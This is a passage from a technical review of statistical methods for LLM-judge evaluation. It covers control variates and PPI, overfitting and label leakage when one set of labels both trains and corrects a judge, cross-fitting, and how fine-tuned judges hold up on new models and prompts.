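Even so, in the wine experiment the networks trained on residual variance kept some advantage after Ye and colleagues tuned λ, so their predictions must also have correlated better with the ratings. Training on residual variance also helped in a LoRA run, where it reduced that variance by 11.6% compared with training on squared error. It gave lower errors than training a network by log-likelihood with each rating as a category at the three smaller budgets, and about the same error at 10,000 labels.

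None of these tests used preference labels, so they give little reason to abandon log-likelihood when training a preference judge.

### Much smaller gains in survey research

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) studied the same division of labels with language models that predict how a particular person will answer a survey. They used two US panel surveys. One recorded what 8,500 people had eaten, from which they estimated average daily calories. The other supplied two opinion questions, one on living standards (691 respondents) and one on the Supreme Court (643 respondents).

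They generated answers in four ways. Two prompted the model with either the person's demographic profile or a "persona" that a language model had written from the person's earlier answers. The other two fine-tuned the model on either earlier rounds of the same survey or a separate collection of survey questions. For the correction, they used the real answers of 100 people and tuned λ.

The last three columns show the gain in effective sample size.

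| Method | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected | Gain: calories | Gain: living standards | Gain: Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier rounds | 35% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuned on other surveys | 86% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Prompted with demographics | 56% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Prompted with a persona | 51% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 5.6% | 1.0% |

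The paper's summary gives a range of 24% to 86% for the uncorrected bias, but the 24% comes from a baseline without a language model. The paper uses "bias" to mean the distance between the estimate and the true average, so the corrected figures of about 3% to 5% include the ordinary sampling error of 100 responses.

Correction made all four methods usable, but the savings were small, and smallest for the fine-tuned models. With λ fixed at 1, every method did worse than human responses alone, reducing effective sample size by an average of 32% to 43%. The tuned λ averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, all below 0.5, which is why λ = 1 did harm. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger set of questions, with λ = 1 failing to reduce the variance on 58 of 68.

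Fine-tuning made the models more accurate but less useful. On the calorie question, the average error for an individual was 815 calories after fine-tuning on earlier rounds, compared with 1,257 for prompting with demographics. But the gain in effective sample size fell for all three models that Krsteski and colleagues fine-tuned, from 7.4% to 5.5% for Llama, from 3.6% to 1.4% for Mistral and from 6.9% to 6.5% for Qwen. The fine-tuned models were much closer to the right average, although the correction would have fixed the average anyway.

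The way the models produced their answers may also have lowered ρ². They were trained to imitate real answers, and each simulated answer was one random draw. Suppose a person's profile explains 10% of the variance in the answers. A model that outputs the expected answer for each profile has a ρ² of 0.10. A model that draws a random answer from the correct distribution for each profile has a correlation of only 0.10 and a ρ² of 0.01, because its draws vary as much as real answers do and the extra variation is noise. Averaging many draws per person would recover most of the loss.

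Krsteski and colleagues tested different ways to split 1,000 responses to the diet survey between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning and rose at larger shares. The gain in effective sample size was highest when 80% went to fine-tuning, but even then it was at most about 2%.

That gain can't account for the responses used for training. If 800 of the 1,000 responses go to training, a 2% gain makes an estimate from the other 200 only as precise as one from 204. By the break-even rule, a judge that saves 2% of the labels justifies using at most 2% of them for training. Every split in the experiment used more, so averaging the human labels on all 1,000 responses, without any training, would have given a more precise estimate.

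Krsteski and colleagues advise spending most labels on correction, and a share of 60% to 80% worked best in their experiment. The break-even rule supports an even larger share. They recommend training on all the responses only when someone wants the simulated respondents themselves, for example to ask them follow-up questions.

### Why the gains differ so much

The two papers differ mainly in how much the model's input reveals about the label. A wine critic writes the review and chooses the rating together, so the text often reveals the rating. The fitted floor of 2.17 is only about a fifth of the variance in the ratings, so the text could explain nearly four fifths of it.

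A demographic profile is far less informative about what someone ate yesterday. Gender had the strongest correlation with calories of any single characteristic, at 0.22, and would save about 5% of the responses on its own. *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) cites an assessment with similar results, in which the answers of simulated versions of real people had an average correlation of about 0.2 with those people's own answers across 164 outcomes. That corresponds to a saving of about 4%.

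Weak inputs only partly explain the language-model methods' small savings. On the Supreme Court question, party affiliation had a correlation of 0.51 with the answers. Using it as the only control variate would have saved about a quarter of the responses, roughly ten times as many as any language-model method saved.

Preference labels lie between these two cases. The judge's input includes both responses, which are far more informative than a demographic profile, but not the voter's reasons. Disagreement between voters also makes the minimum share of variance that the judge can't predict higher than in the wine data. In a balanced pair where two people agree 70% of the time, that minimum is 60%.

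The effect of a higher floor is easy to work out from the wine constants. The table keeps A and β, sets the variance of the labels to 10 and assumes a very large pool:

| Labels | Training share, floor of 22% | Saving | Training share, floor of 60% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 48% | 9% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 62% | 6% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 70% | 4% | 29% |

This is an illustration, because the wine network started from scratch and a pretrained reward model may learn faster. But with the higher floor and 1,000 labels, the best split saves only 5%, less than the 8.3% that Skywork-8B saved on Chatbot Arena without any training. With 10,000 labels, training would be worthwhile, and the best split would use fewer than 600 of them for it.

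## Overfitting when the same labels train the judge and correct it

A judge overfits when it matches its training labels much better than new ones. If the labels used to correct the judge were not in its training data, overfitting only reduces the number of human labels saved. If the judge was trained on them, the estimate itself can be wrong, and its confidence interval is too narrow to reflect the error.

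### A smaller saving or a wrong estimate

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a judge on old votes. After one pass through the votes, the judge's labels have a correlation of 0.5 with the human labels on a new model pair. After ten passes, the correlation is 0.95 on the training votes but only 0.3 on the new pair. The saving in human labels drops from 25% to 9%, but the estimate is still unbiased because the evaluator collected the correction labels after the judge was final. The interval also remains valid because it is calculated from the new labels, and so accounts for the lower correlation.

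In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) simulated judges of decreasing quality. The PPI++ intervals contained the true difference between two models close to 95% of the time, even for the worst judges.

Now suppose that people label 200 items from a pool of 10,000, and the judge trains on those same 200 labels until it reproduces every one. The true win rate is 0.50, the human labels average 0.52, and the judge's output on items it hasn't trained on averages 0.60. The judge's labels equal the human labels on all 200 items, so the measured correlation is 1, λ is 1, and J(k) is 0.52. The pool average is

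J(N) = (200 × 0.52 + 9,800 × 0.60) / 10,000 = 0.598

and the estimate is

0.52 − 1 × (0.52 − 0.598) = 0.598

The human labels cancel out, leaving the judge's own biased average. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem. A predictor that reproduces its labels has no errors on them, so the correction computed from those labels is zero.

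The interval is just as misleading. The variance formula, Var(z) × [(1 − ρ²)/k + ρ²/N], reduces to Var(z)/N when ρ is 1, which gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 0.589 to 0.608, and the true value is about 20 standard errors away. A larger pool would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The human labels alone would have given an interval from 0.45 to 0.59, which contains the true value.

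The problem remains even if the judge has no bias of its own. Suppose training on the 200 labels also moved the judge's average on new items to 0.52. The estimate would then be 0.52, no more accurate than the human average, with a true standard error of 3.5 points. An interval based on a standard error of 0.5 points would contain the true win rate only about 22% of the time.

### Partial memorisation

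Judges rarely memorise every label, but training usually moves their outputs part of the way towards the labels. Let δ be the fraction of the distance between output and label that training closes. If δ = 0.3 and the judge would otherwise output 0.60 for an item, it outputs 0.72 if the human label was 1 and 0.42 if the label was 0.

The table assumes 200 labels, a very large pool, and a judge whose average is 10 points too high and whose true correlation on new items is 0.40. The evaluator computes λ and the interval from the same labels that trained the judge.

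| δ | Measured ρ | λ | Bias of the estimate | Reported standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.2 points | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.45 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 3.4 points | 2.4 points | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 5.2 points | 1.9 points | 20% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 points | 0 | 0% |

Coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value. Real coverage would be somewhat lower than in the table, because the judge's outputs on new items also vary with the labels it was trained on. Tuning λ increases the bias from partial memorisation. With λ fixed at 1, the bias at δ = 0.3 would be 3 points, but the inflated correlation raises λ to 1.75 and the bias to more than 5.

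*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* shows the effect on real house-price data, estimating four regression coefficients from 1,000 labelled houses and a large unlabelled pool. The prediction model trained either on 1,000 other houses or on those plus the 1,000 used for the correction. Over 200 runs, the 90% PPI++ intervals from the model trained only on other houses had 88% to 95% coverage and were 1% to 8% narrower than intervals without predictions. Reusing the labels made the intervals about two thirds narrower, and coverage fell to 47%, 51% and 54% for three coefficients and 88% for the fourth.

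The damage depended on how much of the training data came from the correction labels. When the model trained on 23,000 other houses as well as the 1,000 reused ones, coverage stayed between 91% and 93%. So mixing a few hundred correction labels into a large collection of old votes may do little harm in a single training pass, but fine-tuning mainly on the target pair's labels is risky.

### A clean split

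The simplest remedy is to use each human label for either training or correction, never both. Wang, Ye and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Using Large Language Models with Limited Human Data*, prove that the estimate is then unbiased for any number of training labels. The steps are:

1. Draw the items for labelling at random from the pool.
2. Before anyone looks at the labels, assign s of them at random to training and the other k to correction.
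3. Fine-tune the judge and make all choices about it using only the s training labels.
4. Freeze the judge, then run it on the k correction items and the rest of the pool.
5. Compute the estimate without the s training items.

The last step, leaving the training items out of J(N), is easy to miss but has no drawback. The judge may have memorised those items, so its average on them can differ from its average on new ones. If 500 of 10,000 pool items were training items and the averages differed by 10 points, including them would shift J(N) by half a point.

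*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of language models' biases in political conflicts, followed a similar procedure when developing its judges. It used 20 labelled response pairs to revise the judge's prompt and held out another 179. The researchers allowed at most two rounds of revision and set the criterion for accepting the second before seeing its results. They ran a separate blind study to validate the judges, because the annotators of the earlier labels had seen a previous judge's assessments.

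A control variate also needs labels from annotators who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. If annotators see the verdicts and tend to follow them, their labels agree with the judge more often than independent labels would, and the correction misses part of the judge's bias. This happens even if the judge never trained on those labels.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting trains several judges so that every label can serve both purposes. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this version of PPI:

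1. Divide the n labelled items at random into K equal folds.
2. For each fold, fine-tune a fresh copy of the base judge on the labels in the other K − 1 folds.
3. Have that copy label the items in the held-out fold and the unlabelled items.
4. Compute a control-variate estimate for the fold, using its human labels and this copy's outputs.
5. Average the K estimates.

In an example with 1,000 labels, five folds and λ = 1 (the value that Zrnic and Candès use), each judge trains on 800 labels and is tested on the other 200.

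| Fold | Human average | Judge's average on the fold | Judge's average on unlabelled items | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.516 | 0.584 | 0.580 | 0.512 |

Each judge is trained on neither its held-out fold nor the unlabelled items, so its expected output is the same on both and its bias cancels. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the average is exactly unbiased for any training method. The comparison must use only unlabelled items, because each judge was trained on most of the labelled ones.

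#### The variance estimate

The K judges share most of their training data, so the fold estimates aren't independent, and their spread is not a reliable guide to the error. Zrnic and Candès show that in large samples, with λ = 1, the variance is approximately

Var(z − ẑ) / n + Var(ẑ) / (number of unlabelled items)

where ẑ is the output of an average judge, the one that would result from training many judges on independent sets of labels and averaging their outputs. To estimate these variances, they train more judges on random subsets of the labels, 30 of them in their simulations. That is expensive for a language model. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a formula that needs only the K judges already trained. The first variance comes from the errors on held-out labels, and the second from the judges' averaged outputs on the unlabelled items.

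Both methods require stable training, meaning that judges trained on different folds must converge to the same outputs as the number of labels grows, though those outputs don't have to be accurate. An evaluator can roughly check stability by correlating the K judges' outputs on the unlabelled items. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) also warns that cross-fitting doesn't guarantee a valid interval by itself, even though it ensures that no item is scored by a model trained on that item's label.

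#### Results and costs

Zrnic and Candès compared cross-fitting to a clean split and to using human labels alone, with 100 trials per setting. The table shows the standard deviation, across trials, of the lower end of the 90% interval.

| Quantity estimated | Labels | Folds | Human labels only | Clean split | Cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated average, half the variance predictable | 100 | 10 | 0.191 | 0.275 | 0.177 |
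| Deforested share of the Amazon | 319 | 10 | 0.0195 | 0.0200 | 0.0158 |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 10,000 | 3 | 0.0037 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 |

Coverage was close to 90% for all three methods. The galaxy experiment is the most similar to fine-tuning a judge, because it fine-tuned every layer of a pretrained image model, ResNet50. The reduction from 0.0037 to 0.0029 is equivalent to saving about 39% of the labels. The comparison may be a little unfair to the clean split, because it used a fixed share of the labels for training rather than the best share. That share was half in the simulation and 10% in the other two experiments.

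Cross-fitting can still do worse than human labels alone when the predictions are poor and λ is fixed at 1. In the simulation where the labels were unpredictable, the standard deviation was 0.269 with cross-fitting and 0.212 without it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* likewise found no consistent gain on house prices until the model received a strongly predictive extra variable. Chen, Guo and Li reduce this risk by including a coefficient λ in the cross-fitted estimate.

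Unlike a clean split, cross-fitting loses no labels to training, so on a large pool training is statistically worthwhile whenever it raises the correlation. Suppose that training on 800 labels from the target pair would raise the saving from 8.3% to 20%. With 1,000 labels, five-fold cross-fitting would reduce the variance by 13% compared with using the untrained judge. A clean split, with 800 labels for training and 200 for correction, would instead make the variance more than four times that of the untrained judge.

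Using K folds takes K training runs instead of one. More folds let each judge train on more of the labels (67% with three folds, 80% with five and 90% with ten), but training compute rises in proportion to K. Labelling the pool doesn't have to take K times as much compute, because each judge can label a different random part of it. If the judges are similar, the average is nearly as precise as if every judge had labelled the whole pool.

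### When folds share prompts, conversations or annotators

Random folds are not enough if several labels concern the same item. On MT-Bench, each model pair has about three labels per question, counting both turns of the conversation. If one of the three is held out, five random folds leave a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data. The judge can then partly memorise the answer. It can't do this for an unlabelled question, so the bias no longer cancels.

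The same thing happens with two turns of one conversation, since the second turn contains the first. It can also happen when annotators write their own prompts, as on Chatbot Arena. Someone who often asks for short poems and prefers ones that rhyme may have votes in both the training data and the held-out fold. The judge then predicts that person's held-out votes better than those of people with no votes in the training data.

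The remedy is to put all labels that share a prompt or conversation, or whose prompts are near-duplicates, in the same fold. If annotators write their own prompts, all of one person's labels should stay together too. A clean split needs the same grouping. If the evaluator instead assigns prompts to annotators at random, the prompts carry no information about who voted, so grouping by prompt is enough to keep the estimate unbiased.

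Grouping is harder when each annotator labels a particular kind of prompt and each prompt goes to several annotators, because chains of shared prompts and annotators can link nearly all the labels. *TWICE* (2026), a method for analysing wages, deals with a similar overlap between workers and firms, and the same method would work for annotators and prompts:

1. Divide the prompts into B blocks and the annotators into B blocks, which gives B² combinations.
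2. For each combination, train a judge only on labels that share neither its prompt block nor its annotator block.
3. Use that judge to label the held-out combination.

*Inference in High-Dimensional Panel Models* (2025) uses a similar two-way split for data on many units over time. Applying this split to judges requires training many of them. Three blocks of each kind require nine judges, each trained on 44% of the labels, and five blocks of each kind require 25 judges, each trained on 64%.

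Labels that share an annotator or a prompt can also make the interval too narrow, even if the judge was not trained on any of them. Suppose each annotator labels 20 items and the errors z − λẑ have a correlation of 0.1 between items with the same annotator. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what the usual formula gives, and a nominal 95% interval has only about 75% coverage.

Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a larger failure when estimating how often politicians appear in television news, where standard PPI++ intervals had less than 60% coverage instead of 95%. Their correction adds up the errors within each group and computes the variance from the group totals, so errors in the same direction no longer count as independent evidence. It also works when people have labelled only some of the items in a group, and it can restore coverage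 to 95%.

### Leaks that involve no training

Choosing a judge by its correlation on the correction labels is a mild form of training on them. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 equally good judges on 200 correction labels. Each has a true correlation of 0.5, measured with a standard error of about 0.053. If the measurement errors are independent, the highest measured correlation will be about 0.60 on average. The evaluator would then expect to save 36% of the human labels, when the true saving is 25%. The confidence interval would be about 8% too narrow, and its coverage would fall from 95% to 93%. With 1,000 candidates, which an automatic search over prompts could easily generate, coverage would fall to about 91%.

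These losses are much smaller than those from training on the correction labels, and smaller still when the candidates are checkpoints from one training run, which make similar errors. But the losses are easy to avoid by reserving some training labels for choosing the judge. With cross-fitting, the evaluator must make this choice separately within each set of training folds. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, applies the rule even to informal changes, such as reading the judge's mistakes and adjusting its prompt. Nobody can count the alternatives tried this way, so their effect on the interval is unknown. If ρ on the correction labels is disappointing, the evaluator can use the human labels alone, or improve the judge and collect new correction labels.

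Estimating λ from the correction labels is a smaller leak. From the exact formula of Mani and colleagues for a very large pool with a known Var(ẑ), the bias is

−Cov(z, (ẑ − μ)²) / (k × Var(ẑ))

The bias is zero if the human label is uncorrelated with how far the judge's output lies from its average. For a judge that outputs 1 on 60% of items and 0 on the rest, with a λ of 0.5, the bias is 0.5 points at 20 labels and 0.05 at 200, both tiny compared with the standard error. When labels are few, the confidence interval is a greater concern than the bias. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that PPI++ coverage declined as the total budget grew without a matching increase in human labels, but not when human labels remained a constant share of the budget.

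A reward model may also have trained on public preference data before the evaluator downloads it. Cross-fitting can't remove this leak, since every fold starts from the same base judge. The consequences depend on which items the judge has seen:

- If it trained on the labelled items but not on the unlabelled ones, the estimate is biased, as in the memorisation example.
- If it trained on the whole collection, and the evaluator draws the correction labels from that collection at random, the estimate of the collection's own average remains unbiased. But the measured saving is too high and won't carry over to new responses.

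The second case matters for experiments that use public votes to predict how many labels a judge will save. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* recommends checking for overlap between the two datasets and documenting where the model's training data came from, because no statistical test can prove independence. Votes on newly generated responses, collected after the judge's release, avoid the problem.

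### How to detect a leak

The most useful check compares ρ on the training labels, on the correction labels and on a small set of fresh labels not used to develop the judge. If ρ is high only on the training labels, the judge has overfitted but there is no sign of a leak. If ρ on the correction labels is also well above ρ on the fresh labels, there is probably a leak. The check can detect this before coverage falls much. At δ = 0.1 in the table above, coverage was still 92%, but the measured correlation was 0.59 instead of 0.40. With 200 labels in each set, that difference is about 2.5 standard errors.

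Comparing the variance of the judge's outputs on labelled and unlabelled items can also reveal overfitting, and it needs no extra labels. Memorisation pushes the outputs on labelled items towards 0 and 1, which increases their variance. At δ = 0.3, the variance is 47% higher on the labelled items than on the unlabelled ones, a difference that would rarely arise by chance in a random sample of 200 items.

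Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure for leaks. The evaluator reassigns the human labels to items at random, then trains the judge and computes ρ as usual. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the items, so with 200 correction labels ρ should usually fall between −0.14 and 0.14. A clearly positive value means the judge had access to the labels it is supposed to predict. If some items have several labels, the shuffle must keep each item's labels together, or the test will miss leaks between them.

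Repeated subsampling measures coverage directly, but requires a model pair with many human labels:

1. Treat the average of all the labels as the true win rate.
2. Draw a small share of the labels, such as a tenth, and hide the rest.
3. Run the entire procedure on that share, including training, choosing a checkpoint, estimating λ and computing the interval.
4. Repeat with new draws and count how often the interval contains the true value.

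With 200 repetitions, the standard error of a 95% coverage rate is about 1.5 points. The evaluator must retrain the judge from the original base model for each repetition. If the evaluator trains it once on all the labels and only redraws the correction labels, coverage will look fine even if the judge has memorised every label, for the same reason that a reward model trained on a whole public collection gives an unbiased estimate of that collection's average. Retraining a large judge 200 times usually takes too much compute, but the evaluator can use a smaller judge to test the splitting and the interval formula, though the larger judge may memorise more.

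Even without a leak, an imperfect judge can match every correction label by chance. If a judge matches all 30 human labels, the formula treats it as perfect, but a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would match all 30 in about one sample out of five. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one where the judge wrongly outputs 1 and one where it wrongly outputs 0. These items leave the estimated bias at zero but widen the interval, in this case to about 9 points on either side with a very large pool and λ = 1. Anyone who uses this adjustment should report it.

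## Whether a fine-tuned judge keeps its correlation on new models and prompts

Evaluators fine-tune a judge on human labels for existing models and then use it on a new model, which is usually better than the old ones. The saving in human labels measured during development is therefore only a forecast of the saving on the new model. If the judge's correlation with human labels falls back to its untrained level on the new model's responses, fine-tuning saves no additional labels.

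The responses, the prompts and the people who give the labels can all change between training and use. The effects of these changes are easiest to see in the earlier formula ρ² = Corr(m, ẑ)² × Var(m)/Var(z), where m is the expected human label.

Responses from a new model can lower both factors. The judge may track m less closely because the new model writes in a different style or makes subtler mistakes. People may also disagree more when both responses are good, which lowers Var(m)/Var(z), the ceiling for every judge. New prompts can have the same effects. New annotators change m, but the judge still predicts the old annotators' preferences. Retraining can raise only Corr(m, ẑ), so it can't recover a saving lost to a lower ceiling.

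### Judges trained on older models' responses

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how fine-tuned judges perform when only the responses change. The questions had checkable answers and came from DeepScaleR (olympiad-style mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (multiple choice in 14 fields). Nine language models answered each question 20 times. The "weak" models, mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and the "strong" ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one.

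The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B (only the last two on MMLU-Pro) with three recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate GPT-4o explanations that end in the right verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses explanations that end in the wrong verdict, and trains the judge to make those with the right verdict more probable relative to them. The third recipe combines SFT and DPO. Each judge saw the two answers in both orders and got credit for an item only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

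The table shows the DeepScaleR results on questions that were not in the training data.

| Judge and recipe | Untrained, strong responses | Trained on weak, weak responses | Trained on weak, strong responses | Trained on strong, strong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 27.8% | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 27.8% | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama 8B, both | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
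| Ministral 8B, SFT | 29.1% | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 29.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Ministral 8B, both | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 38.0% | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 38.0% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 24B, both | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

All nine judges trained on weak models' responses did worse on strong models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, the drops were only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

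Much of this fall probably isn't due to outdated training. The three untrained models also did worse on the strong responses, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average fall was 3.6 points with training and 3.5 without it, which suggests that strong models' wrong answers are harder to spot.

The gain from retraining better measures how outdated a judge is. Training on strong instead of weak responses raised accuracy on strong responses by 0.3 to 7.6 points on DeepScaleR and by 1.3 to 4.4 on MMLU-Pro. On DeepScaleR, the gain was at most 2 points with SFT alone and at least 4 with recipes that included DPO.

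Even so, training on old data usually gave most of the gain that training on up-to-date data gave. Mistral 24B with the combined recipe rose from 38.0% to 65.2% on strong responses after training on weak ones, and to 71.1% after training on strong ones, so the old data gave 82% of the gain. On DeepScaleR, this share was between 76% and 98% in eight of the nine cases and 47% in the other, Llama with DPO. On MMLU-Pro, it was between 75% and 89%.

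A judge trained on responses from newer, stronger models also works on older, weaker ones. On weak responses, judges trained on strong ones scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weak ones, and the two groups scored about the same on MMLU-Pro. Most new models are compared with an established one, so one judge can usually assess both. However, training did make the judges depend on the kind of responses they had seen. The untrained models scored higher on weak responses than on strong ones, but eight of the nine judges trained on strong responses scored 1.3 to 3.4 points lower on the weak ones.

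Singh and colleagues also tried updating the old DPO judges instead of replacing them, by training them for one more pass, this time on strong responses. Accuracy on strong responses rose by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral 24B, and didn't change for Ministral. They conclude that the benefit of retraining from scratch "largely disappears", but in their raw accuracies, judges trained from scratch on strong responses were still 3.7 to 4.3 points ahead. Those judges were trained for three passes over the strong responses instead of one, so a longer update might close the gap.

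### From accuracy to correlation

These results measure how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it correlates with human preferences. The test resembles an evaluation of a single model pair in that a judge can't raise its score by recognising the stronger model, because both answers come from the same model. But every item has a correct answer, so disagreement between people doesn't limit the judge's score.

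On a balanced model pair, a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time saves 25% of the human labels. If the share of comparisons it judges correctly in both orders drops by 3.6 points, its ordinary agreement drops by about 1.8 to 3.6 points, because it may still be right in one of the two orders. The saving would then fall to roughly 18% to 22%.

The held-out-model experiments of Zhou and colleagues are consistent with this. Fine-tuning tripled Skywork-8B's saving on Chatbot Arena, but that result compares a trained judge with an untrained one, and Singh and colleagues also found that old training data is far better than none. Zhou and colleagues never trained a judge on the held-out model's own responses, so their results can't show how much more such a judge would have saved.

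The change was also milder on Chatbot Arena, where the held-out model came from the same collection as the training models, and the prompts and voters came from the same website. Because each model was held out in turn, the judge had usually seen both weaker and stronger models. A stricter test would be to train the judge only on models released before a certain date and measure ρ² on later ones.

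### New prompts and new people

Singh and colleagues tested new prompts separately, comparing the judges' accuracy on new responses to training questions with their accuracy on unseen questions of the same kind. On DeepScaleR, 17 of 18 trained judges scored lower on the unseen questions, by 2.1 to 10.2 points, and the largest model lost the most. On MMLU-Pro the loss was about 1 to 4.5 points. The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by at most 2 points, so here the gap does come from training. The judges may have partly memorised the solutions. Memorisation would matter less for preferences, where there is often no single right answer.

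Someone who evaluates every model on the same fixed prompts should get a higher correlation by training the judge on older models' responses to those prompts. This training adds no bias if the items that people label are drawn at random from the pool. But the resulting ρ² is weak evidence of how well the judge will do on new prompts.

Earlier fine-tuned judges lost much more when the task changed. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four judges from 2023: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. On test data built like their own training data, the judges came close to GPT-4 or beat it. On Prometheus's own test set, its scores correlated at 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.

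On MT-Bench, however, the four judges were right 49% to 55% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 67% of the time. On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse response looks more polished, the four judges scored 17% to 47% and GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. Accuracy also depended on the question format. Prometheus, which was trained to grade single responses, was right only 25% of the time when it had to choose between two, but 54% of the time when it graded each response separately and the grades were compared.

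Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. In support, they reported that DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller than the large judges, did about as well on most of the test sets when trained on the same data.

A narrow judge can still be a good control variate, as the fine-tuned Skywork-8B was on Chatbot Arena, because the evaluator only needs a high correlation on one task. Later work suggests that the performance of large general-purpose judges also depends on the task. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges on four datasets in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, and none was best on all of them.

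Often the prompts, responses and annotation rules all change together. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference collection and tested them on others with the same general aim, such as helpfulness. Their 8-billion-parameter models learned from labels produced by a smaller teacher model instead of by humans. Gains on the training collection often failed to carry over to the others. After training on one harmlessness collection, a Qwen model beat its teacher by 1.5 points on that collection but by only 0.5 on another.

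Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's internal representation of a response moves away from that of a frozen copy of the original model. This gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with other training methods. However, one model trained this way on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Le and colleagues measured accuracy, so the penalty's effect on ρ within a model pair is unknown.

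Changing the annotators can lower a judge's correlation more than any other change. In the comparison of two rating panels described earlier, judge scores that correlated with the experts' ratings had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries.

### Judges related to the model they evaluate

Many developers train new models on text written by a stronger model, and the judge may be the same model or a related one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this biases the judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote 30,000 responses, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set. The three large models then compared the students' responses.

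The bias score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini. If the two judges' average is 50%, a student wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other model is. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no such bias.

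More distant relations gave smaller scores:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Bias lowers ρ only if it varies between items. Li and colleagues found that this bias was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on programming and writing.

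They also tried to reduce GPT-4's bias when it judged human-labelled comparisons involving its own student models. They measured this bias as the difference between the judge's error rates in favour of the student and against it. Paraphrasing the responses didn't help, but adjusting the judge's scores with separate data reduced the difference from 17.8 to 7.3. Such an adjustment would save more labels only if it also raised the correlation.

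The judge and the new model are most closely related when the judge is the reward model that developers used to train the new model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that as training goes on, the new model's responses move away from those the reward model learned from, and the reward model's estimates become unreliable. High rewards may then reflect the reward model's mistakes as much as people's preferences. A judge that was not used to train either model is safer.

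### What a lower correlation does to the estimate

When evaluators collect new correction labels and estimate λ from them, an outdated judge does no more harm than an overfitted one. The estimate stays essentially unbiased, and the only loss is that the judge saves fewer human labels.

Keeping the old λ is riskier because, as Zhou and colleagues' proof shows, a wrong coefficient adds Var(ẑ) × (λ − best λ)² to the variance per label. The table gives variances relative to using human labels alone, assuming a very large pool, an old correlation of 0.5, and no change in how much the human and judge labels vary.

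| Correlation on the new pair | Variance with a new λ | Variance with the old λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% |
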